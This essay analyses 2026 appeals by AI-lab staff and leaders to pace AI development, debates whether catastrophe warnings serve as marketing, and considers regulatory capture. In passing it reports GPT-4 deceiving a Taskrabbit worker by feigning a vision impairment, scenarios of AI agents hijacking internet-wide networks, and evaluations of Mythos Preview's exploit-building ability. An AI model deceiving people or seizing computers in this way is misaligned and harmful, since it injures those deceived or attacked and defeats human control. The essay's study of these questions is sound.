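Anyone who signs a call for a pause has to agree that work should stop and when it should stop. "Pacing" means controlling the speed of AI development without specifying what that speed should be, so people who want AI to advance at nine-tenths of its present rate can support it, as can people who want AI to stand still. The word was also less tied to past arguments than "pause" was. Mowshowitz complained that opponents had spent years using the 2023 letter to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they all wanted an immediate halt.

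In July 2026 the signatories asked for the means to carry out a slowdown later, and again did not ask for the slowdown itself. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) summarised these means as tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". Asking for the means first makes sense given the signatories' fourth point. If every lab would slow down only if its rivals did too, each needs a way to check on the others before any of them can start. Demis Hassabis had raised the same difficulty about the 2023 pause.

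The signatories do not describe the tools. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, suggested starting with openness about training runs and labs' internal use of their models, then developing ways for countries to verify each other's compliance. Tim Fist, another commentator, noted that the letter also lacks evidence that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz thought including either the tools or the evidence would have been a serious mistake.

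The statement does not contain "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophe". Its most alarming phrase describes progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", without describing what would follow. Readers could take this to mean anything from expensive computer failures to human extinction. The statement is not apocalyptic by the definition used earlier, because it specifies neither the scale of the harm nor its permanence.

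Some signatories were much more explicit in their personal comments on Pacing the Frontier. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people had to coordinate "to survive". Others mainly wanted to keep open the option of changing pace. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed because such a change "may be needed" and would take preparation.

Not every news outlet kept the letter's distinction between calling for a slowdown and asking for the tools to make one possible. Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter was "not a call to stop". But ABC7 reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down.

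### How many lab employees signed?

The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space (2026). Stan reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the day after, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave 1,273 verified names on 30 July. The count grew slowly after the launch, which suggests the organisers had collected most of the names in private.

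The list included many senior scientists, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, OpenAI's chief research officer, several of Anthropic's founders, and Google's head of AI safety. Dario Amodei was the only chief executive among the twenty names displayed at the top. Mowshowitz found only Elon Musk's lab conspicuously missing.

On the evening of the launch Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduced:

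| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, and took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, where people enter their own employer. Some people never update their profile after leaving a job, and others don't have one. The staff numbers also include sales and office staff, so the share among people who build the models could be much higher. The Google row is the least reliable. DeepMind staff such as Anca Dragan are listed under "Google", so searching by company name counts them together with other Google employees, but the staff number of 10,219 is far too low to cover all of Google.

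The figure for Anthropic is probably about right. Even if LinkedIn overstated the company's staff by half, the share would still be under 15%. The gap between OpenAI and Google might be an artefact.

The shares are harder to interpret. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) is by a supporter who was "categorically in favor" but missed the petition while on holiday, and there must have been others. Some employees may have kept quiet for fear of annoying their managers. At Anthropic, any pressure would have been to sign, because the chief executive had signed. So the 90% who did not sign were not necessarily opposed, and some of the 10% who did may not have felt strongly.

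Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Three years earlier, the pause letter had responded to a similar OpenAI remark by saying that this point had already come.

### September 2026

That changed within weeks, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). He also said that people building the technology believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the news site Harici. These posts have all the features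 of the apocalyptic frame, but his request was modest by comparison. He called on other staff to rethink their work (The Inquirer, 2026).

Coxon wrote alone, so he didn't have to negotiate the wording with anyone. He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told the outlet that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote but weaker evidence that he was right, although he had seen the work from inside both companies. The post announcing his resignation had over 115 million views within about a day. One person can account for several views, but no open letter on AI had spread like that.

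Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that took its central phrase from the July statement. The July signatories had wanted the ability to slow down, but Amodei called for an actual slowdown, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the July attack had shown how a group of AI agents could behave.

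Amodei lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers. In his most specific scenario, a more capable group of agents might, within 6–12 months, take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is hundreds of times the threshold for a catastrophe in California's law but still far from extinction, though he expects the possible damage to keep growing after that. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, his scenario includes a mechanism and a time frame, so readers can check later whether he was right.

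He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each lab gives an outside team the same sort of access as employees, so that the team can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- *Democratic coordination.* Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
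- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step provides a way to check whether a company is keeping its word, which was one of the tools missing in July. Amodei acknowledged that the second step has a limit, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China's.

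He insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he still thought a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense". He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, researchers could learn plenty from the models, and an extra year or two would be valuable. This is a reasonable answer about safety research, but the pause letter also sought time for regulators, audits and liability law, and governments could have started on those with the models of 2023.

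### How rival leaders responded

The leaders of three competing labs publicly agreed with Amodei within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis thought the details needed work "but the direction is correct". Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. Altman and Hassabis had both rejected that letter, so agreeing with Amodei was a bigger change for them.

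Altman, Musk and Hassabis had different things in mind. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Altman expected progress to remain rapid but, because of safety work, "slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Musk had suggested that competitors test each other's models for a week or two before release, since they understand the technology and have an incentive to find faults. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably paid for by the industry and modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

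Two leaders disagreed outright. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that every lab already had the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, and could do so alone. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposed new laws because he considered market forces sufficient, and argued that companies can have both innovation and safety. The July signatories' point about competition is a direct answer to Zuckerberg, because a lab may be able to slow down by itself and still not do so. Zuckerberg countered that labs face "significant liability" if their models do harm. Liability could deter a company from releasing a dangerous product, but it would work poorly against harms too large for any company to pay for.

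Microsoft's leaders took a middle position. Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want "a handful of entities" to control it. Suleyman shared the aim but objected to Anthropic treating its model Claude like a person, which he thought made AI more dangerous. The former Trump official David Sacks suspected the labs of seeking rules that would favour them.

### A campaign led by online creators

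Team Human, a campaign fronted by YouTubers, began collecting signatures that autumn. The first sentence of its two-sentence statement is "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it", and the second calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks visitors for their names and promises that the Center for AI Safety will deliver them to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators claim more than 300 million combined subscribers. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, has 83 million. The total must count many people several times, and subscribing to a channel doesn't mean agreeing with its owner about AI.

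The signed text does not mention extinction, but the accompanying website does. According to the website, AI "could also be the last" thing that ever happens to humanity. Its rhetorical questions start with fake content and scams, move on to elections and children, and end with killer robots and extinction. The pause letter had escalated in much the same way, from propaganda to the loss of civilisation. The plan is stricter than the statement. Governments would track the specialised chips used for frontier AI as they track nuclear materials, an idea Yudkowsky had proposed in 2023, and an international watchdog would check compliance.

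As with the pause letter, people signed for reasons of their own. The creator Joseph's Machines was worried about the July attack. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos signed to fight misinformation.

| Appeal | Date | Stated harm | Request | Addressee | Signatories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Loss of work, freedom and control; possibly extinction | Prohibition until it is safe and the public agrees | Nobody named | Scientists, politicians, clergy, celebrities, the public |
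| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | Machines replacing people at work and at home | 33 principles, including the same prohibition | Mainly AI companies and lawmakers | Unions, faith and parents' groups, commentators |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | AI progress beyond human control | Tools for pacing | US government | Frontier-lab employees |
| Coxon's posts | September 2026 | Death of everyone, possibly within the decade | Rethink your work | Staff of AI companies | One departing researcher |
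| Amodei's essay | September 2026 | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Evaluators, shared limits, global coordination | Other labs and governments | One chief executive |
| Team Human | Autumn 2026 | Loss of control | Global slowdown by agreement | Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels | Online creators and the public |

### The price of a long list

Anyone who reads a draft may object to its wording, so a text that many people will sign tends to be weaker than the views of its keenest signatories. Mowshowitz placed the July statement on the "Pareto frontier", an economists' term for the options where getting more of one thing means giving up some of another. He thought stronger wording would have meant fewer signatures, and that the drafters had got as much of both as they could.

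The signatories' own remarks support this. Ball, who had attacked the October statement, signed in July because the labs needed a plan for slowing down even if they never used it. Another OpenAI employee, known online as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and had never before found such a letter reasonable. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought that an "indefinite ban on AI development" might soon be necessary. The three would probably not all have signed a stronger statement.

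But the October statement mentions extinction, calls for a prohibition and has over 50,000 signatures, so strong wording doesn't always reduce the number of signatories, though it changes who they are. Most of the October signatories would lose nothing if nobody built superintelligence, whereas the July signatories were asking for limits on their own work. The lab heads had accepted the word "extinction" in 2023, when nobody was requesting anything specific. People at the labs seem willing to sign a frightening claim or a practical request, but less willing to sign both together. However, this pattern is based on only a handful of cases, and the models were far more capable by 2026.

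Soares thought the July drafters had conceded too much. He went through their text clause by clause, and Mowshowitz answered him. The drafters opened by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". According to Soares, experts are really arguing over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. His range leaves out experts who consider the danger negligible, but the comparison would hold even at 2%. Mowshowitz agreed that the "not guaranteed" sentence was the most timid in the text.

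Soares objected mainly to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take it to mean the recent hacking incidents, while the signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and that this was the right choice. Soares also objected to the mentions of security measures and oversight. He thought these would be useless against a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and that mentioning them would make readers think ordinary methods could solve the problem. Mowshowitz answered that such measures are necessary even if they aren't sufficient, and that people who accept the need for them can hear later that they aren't enough.

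Soares proposed saying that society might need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but was sure that "stop" would have driven many signatories away. They also disagreed about the word "pace", which Soares called a weasel word and Mowshowitz called a good one. Soares was still glad that the statement existed.

Mowshowitz and Soares agree about the danger but differ over whether a mild statement prepares people for a stronger one or replaces it. Mowshowitz's estimate of what would have been lost by saying "stop" is a guess, because nobody tried the stronger draft. Events over the following two months mostly supported his view, since Amodei turned the July phrase into a call to slow down and three rivals agreed with him. However, the July attack and Coxon's resignation also pushed them in that direction. Events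 supported Soares's worry about ambiguity too. Team Human's website cites the lab employees to support its demand to "slow down AI", a demand the July statement had carefully avoided making.

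## Do warnings of catastrophe work as advertising for AI companies?

Jacob Coxon expected people to doubt his warning. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in September 2026, in a post quoted by Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He was answering a common objection to warnings from AI companies and their staff, which is that talk of catastrophe advertises the power of the companies' products. This marketing argument has four steps:

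1. A company that warns of a catastrophe from its AI implies that the AI is extremely capable.
2. Customers and investors pay more for AI that they believe is extremely capable.
3. So warnings of catastrophe bring AI companies customers and money.
4. Company leaders know this, and issue the warnings for that reason.

Whether warnings bring in money is a separate question from whether leaders issue them in order to sell, since a sincere warning may sell software by accident and a cynical one may frighten buyers away.

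Warnings of catastrophe can work as advertising only if the danger they describe comes from the product's ability. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files because it works badly is dangerous, but nobody will want it more for that. The company must also gain more from looking powerful than it loses through nervous customers, hostile politicians and departing staff.

A warning's value as advertising also depends on whose product it describes. The 2023 extinction statement named no company or model, so Meta, whose leaders did not sign, shared in any publicity it created for AI. A company's warning about its own new model is much better advertising, and the two best-known disputes have been about such warnings.

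### From "criti-hype" to "fear-based marketing"

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and merely adds alarm. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw describes finding the word through the writer Cory Doctorow, who had been complaining about Meta. Meta gains when investors believe its technology can make people buy almost anything. A critic who accuses Meta of mind control accepts that boast, and so may help the company raise money. Vinsel was criticising academics and journalists, whereas the argument that warnings of catastrophe work as advertising is about companies that raise the alarm themselves.

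OpenAI had already faced that accusation over GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, since outsiders could not check the danger of a model they did not have. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

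OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it set up a company to attract investors the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The timing is equally consistent with a pitch to investors and sincere worry. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper at OpenAI, was "anxious to the point of paranoia" about releasing the lab's work.

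By April 2026 Amodei was running Anthropic, and he had a similar dispute with OpenAI, his former employer and Anthropic's main competitor. Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for a general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's message "fear-based marketing". Critics had said much the same about the extinction statement that both men signed in 2023.

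### What the critics claim

Emily Bender, who had objected to the pause letter's use of her work, sees the companies' warnings as boasts. She told the BBC that they were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* suggests that companies publish such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". It examines one from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's training and failures. OpenAI described how GPT-4 had got a worker on the website Taskrabbit to solve a captcha, a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold this on American television as evidence that AI can manipulate people. But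 according to the essay, transcripts show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone on Taskrabbit, given it an account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. OpenAI left all this out. GPT-4 did invent the vision impairment, but the omission made it look much more independent than it was. OpenAI may have had advertising in mind, or may just have wanted a short anecdote.

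The essay also gives a reason to doubt that frightening AI makes an attractive product. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, argued that a machine that really cared about surviving would put its own existence ahead of its owner's work. It might ask to put off a task until tomorrow because it was overheating. Customers who took the scariest stories about AI literally would have a reason not to buy it.

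The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers existed. He thinks Anthropic did the equivalent when it published a report about AI systems improving themselves beyond human control. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and use all their resources to stop the other labs, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

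The Ford comparison works against the marketing argument. Nobody would buy a truck because it might catch fire, so if AI were like trucks, the warnings would drive customers away. The comparison also overlooks that Ford can protect its customers by fixing its own trucks, whereas a rival lab's uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, including Anthropic's customers. A sincere company might therefore keep building because it expects a better outcome if a careful lab is among the leaders. This belief is convenient for anyone who wants to run an AI company, and it may be wrong, but people can hold it honestly, a possibility that Newport's dilemma omits.

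A reader of Newport's blog cited fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew about the dangers of their product and worked hard to hide them. If that is how companies usually protect their profits, publicising a product's dangers is at least an odd way to sell it.

Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, thinks a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, and that the warnings of Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". AI companies need enormous investment before they have shown that their business works, so they have to persuade people that AI is much more than a useful tool. Someone who believes that AI could end civilisation will easily believe that it can handle office email. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and because his claim is only about the warnings' effect, proof that they were sincere would not refute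 it.

However, some of Serazio's own research is evidence against this view. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He mentions commercials in which AI organises a book club and writes a child's fan letter. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they pay for advertising. Serazio could reply that the commercials are for the public and the talk of extinction is for investors, or that a warning impresses people only because it doesn't look like an advertisement.

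### Do company leaders believe the warnings?

Alexander considers the claim about motive "clearly false", first because people with nothing to sell are worried too. In 2024 Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public in 2023. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried.

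Alexander overstates his case in places. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until that spring. He also claims that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, but the survey figures he gives don't compare the two groups. Still, the marketing argument cannot explain why so many academics are worried.

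Amodei's fears also predate his company. In October 2013 he took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that might eventually work with an international body, an idea similar to the plan Amodei published nine years later.

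Hedley reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Motives evidently differed inside a single company, so evidence of Amodei's sincerity reveals little about other executives. Amodei did not invent the danger to sell Claude, but commercial interest could still affect when he speaks about it and how strongly.

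Alexander's other evidence comes from people who gave up money to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a non-profit to warn about AI. Coxon probably gave up millions too.

Some people have said equally alarming things without leaving their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the risk above 10% within the decade and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as The State of AI reported. It seems unlikely that a company would approve such statements as marketing.

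The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the idea that these warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades old. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. That seems about right, since a person can sincerely fear a technology and still exaggerate what the current product can do.

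In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), David Karpf, who studies political communication, had already accepted that the speakers were sincere and that the warnings were not just marketing hype, but he argued that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". In his view, almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked each other into extreme beliefs. He considers hype a by-product of the warnings. He also played down Coxon's sacrifice, predicting that Coxon would probably have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. However, a new salary would hardly replace shares worth millions.

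Karpf is partly right, since the views of people who share friends, employers and reading are not independent evidence. But his explanation does not fit Hinton and Bengio, who spent their careers in mainstream research, and it probably does not apply to most of the 1,580 researchers in the survey.

Newport sometimes sounds closer to Karpf, despite accusing the companies of cynicism. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he calls them "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably", which describes believers better than calculating salespeople.

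Critics also ask why companies so afraid of AI keep building it. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) found no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work after Amodei's September essay. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will slow down only with the rest of the industry. A company with rivals might behave this way whether or not it was frightened, so this is poor evidence for either side.

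People who make the marketing argument can have motives of their own, though that does not refute the argument. Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the idea that safety concerns are a "psyop", possibly run for big technology companies. He said these insiders and groups had their own reasons for wanting AI to stay unregulated.

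### How good at hacking was Mythos Preview?

For Mythos Preview, outsiders could check Bender's complaint that the companies' claims lack evidence. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers all the public evidence its staff could find. It separates vulnerability discovery (finding weaknesses in software) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). An attacker needs both skills. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company's researchers were most worried that the model could combine weaknesses into complete attacks.

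To measure exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Although the intervals overlap slightly, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be much better.

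Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI found that the models had seemed equal partly because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Other tests had become so easy for both models that the results no longer distinguished them.

The evidence on discovery is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered the participants in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in credits to use its models, so they may have been searching harder. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Its main advantages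 in discovery seem to be that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models are not just "hype". Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also reported a step up, in a field where models were already improving quickly. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made a video explaining the danger a few days after the announcement, was less sure, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

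Calling the Mythos warning "unsubstantiated" is therefore too strong, although Anthropic's claim about discovery went further than the public evidence. Altman's phrase could still be fair, because a company can frighten people with true statements, and an accurate description of a remarkable product is excellent marketing.

### Do the warnings sell?

There is little direct evidence on this. The most suggestive case is again Mythos Preview. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by mid-May large companies and governments were "clamoring" for access to models of this kind. They wanted to understand what they would face once attackers had similar tools, so the danger was driving the demand, as the marketing argument predicts.

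But these organisations had a more practical reason than awe to want Mythos Preview, because a model that can break into a bank's software can also help the bank find the holes first. No customer can buy protection from extinction, so the demand for Mythos Preview does not show that apocalyptic warnings sell products. The organisations also wanted a comparable OpenAI model, which Anthropic's warning was presumably not meant to promote.

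Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported two days after Coxon's resignation that investors were not concerned about an AI apocalypse. Peck called the possibility "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for share prices. This supports Serazio, but investors who ignore a danger are not necessarily paying more for shares because of it.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 looks like a natural test. American law requires companies to tell prospective shareholders what could go wrong, and Anthropic published its list on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the list included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

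The risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The gap with Meta's filing is even larger when measured in words, with 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. But length is a poor measure of alarm, since companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a professor who studies listings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its own. Disclosure also protects a company against shareholders who might later accuse it of hiding something.

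If warnings of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize them in its filing. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible and had played down the danger "quite a lot". Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because the filing is extraordinary compared with those of other companies but mild compared with what Hubinger had written in September.

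The sales pitch itself also mentions danger, but in gentler terms. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers", Ortutay reported. Mentioning danger this way makes the company look responsible, which may matter more than raw power to a business choosing a supplier.

Anthropic also told investors that its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Nolan reported a second risk, that customers might delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute that followed Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute is not about extinction, and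 both risks are possibilities that lawyers wrote down, not measured losses. Still, anyone who argues that the warnings work as marketing has to weigh such possible losses against whatever the warnings earn.

Some people believe the warnings are bad for business and have urged Anthropic to run a cheerful advertising campaign instead. In an August 2026 comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Amodei replied that people distrust AI mainly because they have long distrusted companies and governments, and that "actually curing cancer" would do more good than promising to. Critics have accused Amodei both of using fear to sell AI and of giving AI a bad name. Both accusations could be true if the fear attracts investors and repels the public.

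On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. The price closed 17% higher that day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). The warnings in the prospectus did not stop people from buying. Nobody can tell from the price whether they helped, because there was no identical offering without them for comparison. Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy. Months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had attributed the company's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers.

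Researchers could get better evidence by comparing share prices just before and just after a warning. They could not do this for Anthropic in September, when Coxon and Amodei spoke out, because its shares did not yet trade publicly. The shares now do, so researchers will be able to make the comparison after Amodei's next prominent warning, although one warning would not prove much. Researchers could also offer the same AI product to two groups of business customers, warn only one group about its dangers, and see which group was willing to pay more.

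## Do the warnings help leading companies against their competitors?

A warning that attracts no customers could still make money for an AI company if it led to a law that hurt the company's rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms get a law or a regulator to serve their interests instead of the public's. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the usual outcome of regulation, because a few firms with a lot at stake lobby much harder than millions of consumers with a little at stake each. The capture argument about AI is that warnings of catastrophe promote rules that favour leading companies over their competitors. Alexander considers this the most popular cynical explanation for the warnings, but he thinks it is false.

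### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere campaigners can help people with less noble motives. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because legal shops had to close for the day. A politician could please both groups with one vote and mention only the Baptists' reasons. Yandle, who had reviewed federal regulations as a government economist, thought that rules with both kinds of supporter were the most likely to last.

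The Baptists who campaigned against alcohol were sincere, and alcohol does harm people. Proving that Dario Amodei or Geoffrey Hinton is sincere therefore does not refute the capture argument.

Moral campaigners and firms often want different versions of a rule. In 1977, for example, Congress changed the Clean Air Act so that new coal power stations had to remove a percentage of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while mining interests in the eastern states, where much of the coal is high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have been cheaper but would not have protected eastern mines.

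Open letters on AI leave leading companies plenty of room to shape regulation in their favor. The 2023 extinction statement contains no policy, and the pause letter lists new rules in little detail. If such letters persuade legislators to act, someone else has to draft the law, and AI companies can afford many lobbyists to influence the drafting.

### The cost of compliance

A safety law could help a large company. Suppose the law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. Then suppose it exempts firms with revenue under $500 million.

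| | Small firm | Large firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $50 billion |
| Cost with no exemption | $20 million (20% of revenue) | $20 million (0.04% of revenue) |
| Cost with the exemption | Nothing | $20 million (0.04% of revenue) |

Without the exemption, the small firm might have to close. If all its customers moved to the large firm, the large firm would gain five times its compliance costs in revenue. With the exemption, the law gives the small firm a slight advantage.

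The exemption might also lead growing firms to sell themselves to larger rivals, because a company whose revenue reaches $500 million suddenly has to pay 4% of it. It protects small firms only while they stay small, and the leaders may worry more about the few that are about to catch up.

A firm can sometimes afford more than its revenue suggests. A new lab with rich investors might have hardly any sales and still spend $1 billion on training, so $20 million in compliance costs would add 2%. Alexander has estimated that safety regulations add at most 1–2% to the cost of training, according to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to one of his essays. If that is right, compliance costs would not keep out anyone who could otherwise afford to build a frontier model. A licensing requirement could still keep out newcomers by delaying them, since a model may be out of date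 after a six-month wait for approval.

### Who is supposed to gain?

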